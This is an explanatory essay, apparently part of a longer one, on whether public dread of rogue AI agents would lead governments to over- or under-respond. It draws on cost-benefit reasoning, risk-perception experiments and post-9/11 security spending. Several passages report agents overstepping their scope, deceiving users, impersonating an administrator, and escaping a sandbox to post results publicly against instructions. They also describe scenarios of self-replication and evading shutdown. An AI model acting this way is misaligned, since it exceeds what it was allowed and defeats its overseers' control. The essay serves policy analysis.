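# Whether public fear of AI would produce over-response or under-response to rogue agents

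## What counts as too much or too little response to a rogue agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out long tasks on its own by running code, browsing the web, sending messages and logging in to other systems. An agent is rogue if it takes consequential actions nobody authorised and its operators have not contained it. Stopping it may only require cancelling a password, but it may also require switching off computing services that hospitals, banks and shops depend on. In that case, somebody has to decide whether the danger justifies the disruption.

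One prediction about that decision is that governments and companies will tend to do too little, because people see the losses a shutdown causes but not the harm it prevents. The opposite prediction is that a frightened public will push them to do too much, as critics think happened after terrorist attacks and nuclear accidents. "Too much" and "too little" need to be defined before evidence can support either prediction.

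### The word "rogue"

Definitions of a rogue AI differ mainly in how severe the loss of control must be. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that developers or users did not intend. A rogue AI is then any system responsible for such an event. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a much narrower definition from the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The wider definition is more useful for judging responses because it includes small incidents, which is where decisions about containment start.

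Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the related idea of a "rogue deployment". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

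Going rogue is a matter of degree. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case by overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and by deception. Twenty-five of the incidents involved some of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. An agent that oversteps stays rogue until it is noticed and loses its access, which could take a minute or a week.

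Many writers reject the word "rogue" altogether. It became common in the summer of 2026, when agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during tests. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, reported that the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to such language because it makes the problem of control even harder. Seth said the agents in the Anthropic case were only doing what people had told them to do. Ahmed also used the researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" for the way designers, deployers, business clients and users can each blame somebody else. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argued that the word lets companies avoid responsibility for actions they had neither predicted nor restricted. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, Anika Collier Navaroli endorsed the Associated Press's advice that journalists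 explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

The point about responsibility is a good one, but the claim that the agents merely followed instructions is true of only some incidents. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an OpenAI model that was explicitly instructed to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to confine it, so that it could post them publicly on GitHub. Critics of the word "rogue" can also take the danger seriously. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody called the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism but found it worrying that agents had impersonated a website's human administrator. "Rogue" can therefore stay as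 a label for an unauthorised and uncontained situation, without implying intent or consciousness. The critics' concern still matters when a government has to choose between acting against a model and acting against the company that left the security gap.

### From one credential to the power grid

Containment is any measure that stops or limits a rogue agent, from revoking one credential to shutting down cloud services or pausing AI development. Gruetzemacher sorts these measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

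| Class | Typical measures | Reach of the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating one system, automatic kill switches | At most a single data centre |
| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, cutting parts of the network, recalling robots | Services that share the infrastructure |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of power and production | Medical, food and water supplies, probably for billions of people |

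The steps between the classes are uneven. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big for one data centre will rarely be limited to two or three, since it will probably involve many coordinated agents or copies spread across many machines. The next step up may therefore cost many times as much as the one before.

Some of these measures can work automatically. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Gruetzemacher proposes similar circuit-breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to step in. These circuit-breakers are cheap to install and quick to reset. For an agent that tries to evade control, Gruetzemacher prefers escalation, in which officials authorise measures one at a time and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Automatic triggers are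 generally a bad fit for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

Vermeer examined the most extreme responses to a rogue AI. One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. Another option is to shut down the global internet, which would cripple essential services and probably still leave parts of the network running. A third is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or deprive it of computing power. Such programs are speculative and might themselves escape control. Vermeer concluded that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide.

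A pause in AI development also belongs on the range of responses, but a pause on training could only prevent future rogue agents and would do nothing about one that already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes controls on training new models from controls on inference, the running of existing models. Once a dangerous system has been trained, limits on inference become more important relative to limits on training.

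### Why societies might do too little

The under-response thesis is that societies will do too little about rogue agents because people can see the burdens of containment but not the harms it prevents. It has four premises.

The harm containment causes is easier to see than the harm it prevents. When a cloud region is shut down, customers notice within minutes, and companies can soon estimate their lost sales. If the shutdown prevents an attack, there are no victims to count, and even experts may be unable to establish afterwards whether an attack was coming.

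The cloud providers, AI companies and large customers that lose from a shutdown are also organised: they are few, know what they stand to lose, and employ people to argue their case. The people a shutdown protects are spread across the population, and most never learn they were at risk. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, used this pattern to explain why AI companies and governments put so little into preparing for failures. The benefits of preparation are diffuse, while the burden falls on whoever has to slow development, narrow a product's use or pay for standby capacity, so each actor has a reason to leave it to the others. Mengesha also cited experimental games about climate change, in which cooperation collapses when players do not know where the catastrophic threshold lies, even if they want to cooperate and understand the stakes.

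The last premise is that an official who orders a shutdown can be blamed for the disruption. If nothing bad follows, critics will call the order needless, and the official cannot prove them wrong.

Mengesha's argument concerns preparation, which happens when few people are thinking about the danger. It applies less well during an emergency, when the people at risk may be the most vocal in the country. But neglecting preparation can also lead to hesitation in an emergency because, according to Gruetzemacher, leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know their society can survive it.

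### Why they might do too much

The opposing thesis rests on public fear. A dread risk is one that feels catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary, and people fear it more than its expected toll would warrant. A rogue agent fits that description closely. If people also show probability neglect, reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is, telling them the odds are low will not calm them much.

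The novelty of rogue agents makes over-response more likely. Drivers can weigh news of a crash against a lifetime of ordinary journeys, but hardly anyone has comparable experience with rogue agents, so one alarming case can shape their view of all of them. When voters demand action, a ban or a shutdown is more visible to them than better logging, even where logging would do more good. Officials may also expect to be blamed for inaction, because investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster, and warnings are so common that they usually find one.

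Both theses assume that people respond to what they can see. They differ on whether an outage or a disaster will be in view when an official has to decide, and on which of the two the official has more reason to fear. Early reactions do not settle which thesis is right. IST observed that analyses of the summer's incidents had either been very alarmist or played the incidents down a great deal, but this is one institute's impression and fits both theses equally well. A large response would not settle the question either, since it may be exactly right for a large danger.

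### A standard of proportion

An over-response is a response whose cost exceeds the harm it could be expected to prevent, judged on what was known when it was chosen. An under-response is weaker or later than one whose extra cost would have been repaid by the extra harm it could be expected to prevent. Both definitions rest on a standard piece of cost-benefit reasoning, in which a measure is worth taking when

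C < p × f × H

C is the full cost of the measure, including the harm from any disruption it causes. H is the size of the threatened harm if it occurs and nobody acts, p is the probability that it will occur, and f is the share of it that the measure would prevent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that shutting down part of a cloud provider costs $2 billion (C) and would avert 60% (f) of a possible $100 billion harm (H). If the probability of the harm is 5%, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 billion, or $3 billion, which exceeds the cost. If the probability is 1%, the expected benefit is $0.6 billion, and the same shutdown is an over-response. The break-even probability is C ÷ (f × H), or about 3.3% in this case.

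A measure can pass this test without being the best one available. Suppose that revoking the agents' credentials would cost $0.1 billion and avert half the harm. At a probability of 5%, going on to the full shutdown would cost another $1.9 billion and avert only another tenth of the harm, worth $0.5 billion in expectation. The shutdown passes when compared with doing nothing but fails when compared with revoking credentials. This matters for incidents like those of 2026, because the three enabling conditions that IST found each time (some safety classifiers switched off, no real-time monitoring, and a route to the internet) all have Class 0 remedies.

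The standard is hard to apply in hindsight. If the probability of harm is 5%, then in 19 cases out of 20 there would have been no attack anyway. The public sees a $2 billion shutdown and no attack, and concludes that the money was wasted. The official looks little better in the twentieth case, because the shutdown averts only 60% of the harm. The public sees $40 billion of damage on top of the cost of the shutdown, but not the $60 billion saved. Yet across 20 such decisions, the shutdowns cost $40 billion and save $60 billion. Hindsight can also make a correct decision not to act look wrong. An official who rightly declines the shutdown at a probability of 1% will look prudent in 99 cases out of 100, but the remaining case will lead to an inquiry and make the official look negligent.

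Suppose an official cares only about avoiding blame, and will be blamed for ordering a shutdown if no harm was coming and for doing nothing if it was. At the break-even probability of one in 30, the odds against the harm are 29 to 1, so the official's interest matches the public's only if blame for a missed disaster is 29 times as heavy as blame for a needless shutdown. If it is ten times as heavy, the official will fail to order some justified shutdowns, and if it is a hundred times as heavy, the official will order some unjustified ones. Real officials have other motives, and the figure of 29 applies only to this example. Still, the example shows that fear of blame for inaction produces over-response only if that blame is heavy enough to outweigh the rarity of the disaster.

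False alarms also do harm that the outage bill leaves out. Mengesha notes that they erode the credibility of the warning system and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up undetected. A full estimate of C would include the risk that a needless shutdown makes a necessary one harder to order later.

### What delay does to the sum

When rogue agents can copy themselves, waiting to respond leaves more of them to remove. METR has analysed a "rogue replication" scenario. In Longterm Wiki's summary, the agents acquire resources, evade shutdown and might grow to the equivalent of millions of human workers. As an illustration, if the number of rogue agents doubled every week, waiting three weeks would leave eight times as many to remove.

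If the cost of removal also doubles every week, a measure that costs $250 million today will cost $2 billion in three weeks. At the example's lower probability of 1%, the expected benefit is $0.6 billion, so the measure is worth taking today or next week, when it will cost $500 million, but not the week after, when it will cost $1 billion. An official who waits for stronger evidence may find that the evidence hasn't changed and the measure now costs more than its expected benefit. If stronger evidence raises the probability to 5%, acting in three weeks is still worthwhile, but the expected net gain is $1 billion, compared with $2.75 billion for acting today, even if the agents do no damage in the meantime.

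Acting quickly matters most during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has recently begun to operate independently but still depends on computers that people can identify and has no backup copies elsewhere. Even then, a few days of investigation may show that the alarm was false, and that information is more valuable when the measure being considered is more disruptive. The danger of delay is therefore a strong argument for quick Class 0 measures but a much weaker one for quick Class 2 measures.

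A response that starts promptly can still fail if it ends too early. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, containment only holds a threat in place, and neutralising it is a separate task. If officials restore the network while a dormant copy of the agent survives on someone's home computer, the shutdown will have caused disruption without removing the threat.

### Catastrophic tails

Some researchers think a rogue AI could do so much harm that the $100 billion used for H so far would be trivial by comparison. If H is instead $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year, and the shutdown still costs $2 billion with f at 0.6, the shutdown is worth its cost at any probability above one in 30,000. At one in 10,000, its expected benefit is $6 billion. A government that spends heavily to prevent an outcome it thinks very unlikely is therefore not necessarily panicking.

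A second argument for precaution in such cases does not depend on the exact figures. Averaging harms and benefits over many decisions makes sense when a society survives its mistakes and can make up the losses elsewhere. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control would leave no later decisions to average over. Many people therefore think it reasonable to sacrifice more to prevent an irreversible loss than its expected value alone would justify.

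But this reasoning can justify almost any measure. Someone who wants a measure can raise H until it passes, and no evidence available today could show whether the probability is one in 10,000 or one in ten million. In the example, the lower probability cuts the expected benefit from $6 billion to $6 million. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God a good bet at any odds, and Techdirt jokingly filed Moody's article under "Pascal's-AI-wager".

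Containment can itself cause a catastrophe, and any decision to use it should account for that risk. Vermeer argues that a nuclear pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to threaten people more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, and only if it did not provoke a nuclear war. Gruetzemacher likewise accepts Class 2 measures only where the threat is worse than the nearly certain catastrophe of shutting down critical infrastructure. By the inequality, a shutdown that does half as much harm as the disaster it is meant to stop, and averts 60% of that disaster, is justified only when the probability of the disaster is above 83%. If it does more than 60% as much harm, it is not justified even when the disaster is certain. Gruetzemacher therefore asks for extremely high confidence before anyone takes such a step, but concedes that this confidence may not be available quickly.

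The tail argument is therefore strongest for measures that cost little compared with the harm and could not cause a disaster themselves, such as monitoring, spare capacity and rehearsed shutdown plans. For drastic measures, it also needs evidence that the threat is real and that the measure would work, because even an enormous H cannot justify a measure whose f is zero.

### Size, speed and target

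Responses to a rogue agent vary in at least three ways (size, timing and target), so a single scale from too little to too much can't fully describe them. A small measure on the first day may do more than a huge one in the fourth week, and a large, prompt measure against the wrong system may achieve nothing.

A misdirected response is costly but aimed at the wrong target, so it does too much and too little at once. In the inequality, C is high and f is close to zero. The objections to the word "rogue" have practical importance here. Brookings, a Washington research institute, warns that human-like terms in policy can blur who is responsible for a system. Officials who see the model as the culprit may ban it and take no action against the company whose testing environment had an open connection to the internet.

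Identifying the right target is difficult even for people who try. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US national security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution of the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. Officials who mistake a rogue agent for a foreign government's weapon may retaliate against that government while the agent keeps running.

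Imagine that rogue agents are using stolen credentials to spread across rented servers abroad. The government spends three weeks arguing about whether the reports are true. Then, under public pressure, it suspends the country's most popular chatbot, which is unconnected to the agents, and halts the training of new models for a year. Businesses lose billions, but the stolen credentials still work, and there are now eight times as many agents as at the first report.

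## Experiments on how fear changes judgements of risk

The prediction that a frightened public would demand too strong a response draws on about fifty years of research into how people judge hazards. Some of that research suggests the public could instead demand too little, because people also neglect dangers they have heard about but never experienced.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants then rated each one on nine scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

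Many of the scores rose and fell together, and factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many ratings, reduced the nine scales to two. Paul Slovic and colleagues called these dimensions dread risk and unknown risk in later, larger studies. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. It scores high on the unknown dimension if it seems new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both, and bicycles scored low on both. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported that dread mattered most, and that the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely than the public's did.

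Later work supports the importance of dread more than the neat division into two dimensions. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine similar scales. The ratings explained about 82% of the variation in how risky the average person thought each source was. One dimension, made up largely of dread items, accounted for most of this, and newness was at least as closely tied to it as to the second dimension. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension, separate from dread. People might likewise see rogue agents as uncontrollable without finding them especially dreadful.

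*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* is more critical. It argues that novelty matters little, that researchers measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk and policy attitudes unexplained. If the last point refers to differences between individuals, it is consistent with the 82% figure, because Hussain and colleagues predicted averages. The model may be good at showing which hazards a population fears most but poor at predicting what any one person will want done about them.

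Slovic also argued that an accident's effect on society depends on what people take it to mean. A train crash that kills dozens may have little effect beyond the victims' families and friends, because people already understand how trains fail. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can bring lawsuits, tighter rules and opposition to a whole industry, because people treat it as a sign that worse is coming. Slovic's group asked people to rate how strongly an accident with each of 30 hazards would serve as a warning, and dreaded and unfamiliar hazards scored highest.

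Treating a small accident as a signal is often sensible. Engineers learn little from one more train crash, but an AI agent's first escape from a test environment is real evidence about how well companies confine such systems. People over-respond only if they infer more from the accident than it justifies, and ratings of signal value do not measure whether they do.

### Where AI falls on the two dimensions

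AI seems likely to be a hazard that people both dread and find unfamiliar. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), citing earlier studies, describes it as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Generative AI was the only hazard to score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, but the workers rated it and ordinary web browsing lowest for overall riskiness, below phishing and malware.

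Across the seven hazards, perceived risk rose with dread but had little to do with unfamiliarity, so the novelty of AI did not lead to alarm. Dread was moderate for all seven hazards, and none resembled a reactor accident or a terrorist attack, so "high dread" here means high for an online hazard.

The questionnaire defined generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT and DALL-E among the examples, so the workers were not judging an agent that steals credentials and copies itself. No one seems to have measured separately where autonomous agents fall on the two dimensions, so calling a rogue agent a dread risk remains an inference from its characteristics.

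The closest evidence is four experiments with 2,702 American adults, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025). Participants read about a fictional AI assistant called Corion. In some versions, Corion could switch itself on and had abandoned its calculations to read about the wind. In others, it did nothing until somebody turned it on. Three of the experiments varied autonomy, and in each of them the autonomous version made people see AI in general as slightly more harmful. The effect was small in the first experiment (0.28 standard deviations) and tiny in the largest, where autonomy explained about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm.

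Portraying an AI as autonomous did not increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments. People who saw more harm in AI tended to favour bans, but slightly increasing how much harm they saw did not change their views on bans. An AI that takes up reading is a mild stimulus, and an account of real sabotage might have had more effect.

Some of the gap between public and expert opinion may come from different estimates of probability. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared how American voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios, and the voters thought the risks significantly more likely. If the voters are overestimating these probabilities, better information could correct their estimates, but it would do much less for people who ignore probabilities altogether.

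### Paying to avoid shocks and arsenic

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this kind of neglect in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imagined experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Other participants faced a chance of losing $20 instead. Some people read that the chance was 1%, and others 99%. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) gives the median answers.

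| Bad outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the payment rose 18-fold for the cash loss but less than one and a half times for the shock. The median payment to avoid a certain shock was $19.86. If that is what avoiding a shock is worth, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 20 cents and avoiding a 99% chance about $19.66. By that measure, people offered 35 times what it was worth to avoid the unlikely shock, but only about half what it was worth to avoid the nearly certain one.

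Probability neglect can therefore cause over-response or under-response. Zeckhauser and Sunstein concentrate on rare disasters, where it makes people overreact, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it also makes people respond too weakly to likely ones. If the danger from rogue agents went from remote to probable within a few months, a frightened public might demand too strong a response at first and then barely raise its demands as the danger grew.

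Each of Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants saw only one probability, which makes a sensible answer harder to find. Someone who had to price both a 1% chance and a 99% chance would probably notice that $7 and $10 were too close together. Officials facing a single emergency may also lack a comparison, unlike those who weigh several threats at once.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein then tested whether vivid wording alone could make people neglect probability. In 2008 they asked 67 Harvard law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The students chose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more". Some read about a risk of 1 in 100,000 and others about 1 in a million. Some students in each group also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs.

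| Cancer risk | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Mean $241, median $100 (20 students) | Mean $250, median $100 (13 students) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Mean $59, median $25 (19 students) | Mean $212, median $200 (15 students) |

Students who read the plain description paid about four times as much, on average, to remove a risk ten times as large. With the vivid description, this difference almost disappeared, and the median payment was higher for the smaller risk. The vivid wording hardly changed what students paid to remove the larger risk, but it more than tripled the average payment for the smaller one.

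The groups were small, and the list of amounts made proportional answers difficult. A student who would pay $100 to remove the larger risk had to choose between $0 and $25 for the smaller one. Paying $25 to remove a one-in-a-million risk implies spending $25 million to prevent one death, while US agencies usually value a life at around $10 million. The plain group was therefore overpaying too, perhaps because the word "cancer" is frightening by itself.

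A second study instead asked students in the same class how much they would have to be paid to accept a shock, under rules that rewarded honest answers. The median for a shock that day was $50, whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance of happening. Zeckhauser and Sunstein had also expected students to demand more for a shock a year later, because of the anxious wait, but found no significant difference. With only 12 to 23 students in each group and a few extreme answers, the study could easily have missed a real effect of either timing or probability.

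Anger can have the same effect as fear. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes research by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared people's responses to radiation from nuclear waste, which outsiders impose on them, and from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. People took a radon risk of 1 in 100,000 more seriously than one of 1 in a million, but they responded the same way to both levels of risk from nuclear waste. Outrage had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold increase in risk. An agent that escapes from a company's test is more like nuclear waste than radon, so people may respond strongly to it even when the odds of harm are very low.

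Labels also affect how much people will pay. In another study that Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite, people offered more for flight insurance against "terrorism" than for insurance against all causes, which would also cover terrorism. The word "rogue" may have a similar effect.

### Warnings and experience

In most of these experiments, people read about a danger and its probability. People learn about everyday dangers from experience, and when they learn this way, they tend to give rare events too little weight.

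Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared learning from descriptions with learning from experience in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half of the 100 students read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The other half could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid before making a choice that counted. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the description, 64% accepted the small certain loss to avoid the large rare one, compared with 28% of those who learned by sampling.

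Small samples explain part of the difference. Students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times, or about seven times per button, and someone who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Students also gave more weight to the outcomes they had seen most recently.

The public first learns about a novel threat from warnings and news reports, and people overweight rare events that they learn about this way. If months then pass without serious harm, people start to rely on experience, and the warnings seem more exaggerated with each quiet month. Small incidents that end harmlessly may also reassure people, even when experts regard those incidents as narrow escapes. Slovic told Zeckhauser and Sunstein that people cannot stay afraid for long, which would make concern fade faster. A society could therefore demand too strong a response in the first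 weeks and accept too weak a response a year later, even though the danger had not changed.

A year without a serious incident is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose people think the monthly chance of a serious incident is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%. The chance of a year without one is 78% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower. After such a year, their probability for the higher rate should fall only from 50% to about 45%.

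Nobody has yet followed public reactions to rogue agents through such a cycle. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found many studies of what people think about AI risks but little systematic research on how those views form. The early overreaction may not happen. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich (2025) found that people worried more about immediate problems, such as job losses and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity. Concern about these problems stayed high even after people read dramatic warnings about the future.

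Experience can also increase fear. People give more weight to recent events, so a serious attack would push them towards over-response.

### Large numbers and single precautions

Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger. People who read about one named girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to the girl's story lowered the average donation to $1.43. Slovic calls this loss of feeling "psychic numbing".

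People can dread hazards that may kill many at once and still show numbing, if the possibility of mass death frightens them but each further increase in the toll adds less fear. In the inequality C < p × f × H, strong emotion would then weaken people's response to the size of the harm (H) as well as its probability (p). Zeckhauser and Sunstein planned to study the weaker response to H as "payoff neglect". A disaster that could do a thousand times as much damage as another would not cause a thousand times the concern, so people may under-respond most to the threats that could do the most harm.

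Elke Weber has described another source of under-response, the single-action bias, in which people take one protective step and then stop, even when several would be better. Weber's evidence includes American farmers worried about climate change, who changed their farming methods, used the futures market to protect themselves against price changes, or supported government action, but few did more than one of these. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's, because the farmers may have decided that one measure was enough. If governments behave the same way, a misdirected first step might relieve the public's worry and leave the agents running.

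### Whether dread is a mistake

Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that much public fear is mistaken, because people worry about vivid, unlikely disasters while ignoring larger everyday risks. He wants governments to check popular demands with cost-benefit analysis before acting on them.

Slovic replies that people are judging something other than the number of deaths. In an early study by his group, lay participants estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths in an average year, yet rated it the highest for risk. They knew that it killed few people, but they were concerned about its potential for catastrophe and their lack of control over it, neither of which is captured by a count of average deaths. On this view, a society may reasonably spend more to prevent deaths from a risk that people never agreed to than to prevent the same number of deaths from a chosen risk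 such as mountaineering.

Dan Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that disputes about risk often reflect different ideas of a good society. For example, people who distrust big business see its technologies as dangerous, while people who value individual enterprise see them as safe. In their view, officials who treat one side's fears as a cognitive error are choosing between those values while claiming only to correct mistakes. Sunstein replied that people's values may shape their beliefs about a danger but do not make those beliefs true, and that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values without copying their factual errors.

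The arsenic experiment helps to separate a preference from a mistake. If people consider a death caused by a rogue agent five times as bad as a death on the road, because they never consented to the risk, they should pay five times as much to avoid the same chance of it. But they should still pay about ten times as much to remove a rogue-agent risk that is ten times as large, because the weight they give each death is the same at either probability. Concern about control and consent can therefore justify paying more to avoid a dreaded risk, but it can't explain why students given the vivid description paid almost the same to remove risks that differed by a factor of ten.

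Slovic and those who agree with him could answer that people object to being put at risk at all, however low the probability. Zeckhauser and Sunstein consider a version of this for nuclear waste, in which people want a roughly fixed sum for their outrage and a smaller amount for the risk itself. This answer is plausible when a company exposes the public to an escaped agent. It does not work for the arsenic experiment, because the plain and vivid versions differed only in how they described the disease.

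A fair estimate of H should therefore include the value that people place on human control and on being asked. A government that spends more on rogue agents than on a familiar hazard with the same expected death toll is not necessarily over-responding. But the extra spending is much harder to justify if the government would spend the same amount when the probability was a tenth as high.

### From individual answers to public decisions

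Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that a democratic government is likely to neglect probabilities when its citizens do, because officials respond to the public and share its psychology. Their experiments did not test whether this neglect carries over to government decisions. The law students said how much they would pay for one precaution for themselves. They did not choose between responses to a rogue agent, such as revoking its credentials or closing a data centre. Unlike the students, officials also hear from advisers, rival departments and companies arguing for cheaper measures. Zeckhauser and Sunstein see cost-benefit review by bodies such as the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs as a check on public alarm, although an emergency may leave no time for it.

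Politics could also make overreaction worse. Zeckhauser and Sunstein point out that the people who demand protection from an environmental risk are often not the ones who pay for it. A voter who would give up $7 to avoid a shock might support a shutdown that costs a cloud provider billions. The shutdown may also reassure people, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein count as a real benefit. They compare such measures to mounted police, whose horses' hoofbeats calm a neighbourhood more than squad cars do.

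Most importantly, only one side of the choice in these experiments was frightening. Participants weighed a shock or cancer against money. An official deciding whether to shut down a cloud region has to weigh a frightening agent against hospitals that can't open their patients' records. People may also neglect the probability of harm from the shutdown. A vivid account of one patient dying during an outage could make a shutdown politically impossible, even if such deaths were very unlikely and the agent was about to do far more harm.

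## Security spending and travel after 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four American airliners. They crashed two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field after passengers fought back. About 3,000 people died. The reaction to the attacks is the clearest case for the view that dread leads to over-response, and it is documented well enough to check whether a frightened government neglects probabilities as its citizens do.

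### A trillion dollars in ten years

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated that the United States spent $690 billion more on domestic security in the decade after the attacks than it would have at 2001 levels. Federal departments accounted for $360 billion of this. Intelligence agencies, state and local governments, and private companies each added about $110 billion. Indirect costs such as airport delays, insurance premiums and lost output came to another $417 billion. Neither total includes the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

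Much of the money went through the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002. To decide which targets to protect, the department often gave each one up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 points for the likelihood of an attack. It added the two scores instead of multiplying them, so a target that nobody would attack could score 80 and outrank one that terrorists were certain to attack but that scored only 50 in total.

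This is probability neglect written into an official procedure, but fear may not fully explain it. In 2010 the National Research Council reviewed the department and praised its methods for natural disasters, but found those for terrorism inadequate. Terrorist attacks do not have the long records that exist for floods and hurricanes, so some of the neglect may have come from a lack of data.

### How often attacks would have to happen

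Mueller and Stewart solve the inequality C < p × f × H for p to find how often attacks would have to happen to justify the spending. They don't need to estimate how likely terrorism is until the last step.

They set C at $75 billion a year, the increase in federal, intelligence, state and local spending by 2009. They assume that the security measures of 2001, together with a more alert public, removed 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%. Both choices favour the spending, because C omits private costs and the wars, and 45% is generous given that the first measures a country adopts are usually the most effective.

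If each attack would cause $100 million of damage, the new spending has to stop 750 attacks a year to pay for itself. If it stops 45% of the attacks that would occur with no security at all, there would have to be 1,667 of those a year, or more than four a day. With only the older measures and an alert public, the country would suffer half as many, which is a fairer estimate of what Americans would have experienced without the new spending. The table gives both rates.

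| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Break-even rate with no security | Break-even rate with older measures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Small bombing or shooting | 1,667 a year | 833 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year | 17 a year |
| $200 billion | Attacks of 11 September | One every 14 months | One every 29 months |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear bomb in a port | One every 6 years | One every 12 years |
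| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | One every 30 years | One every 60 years |

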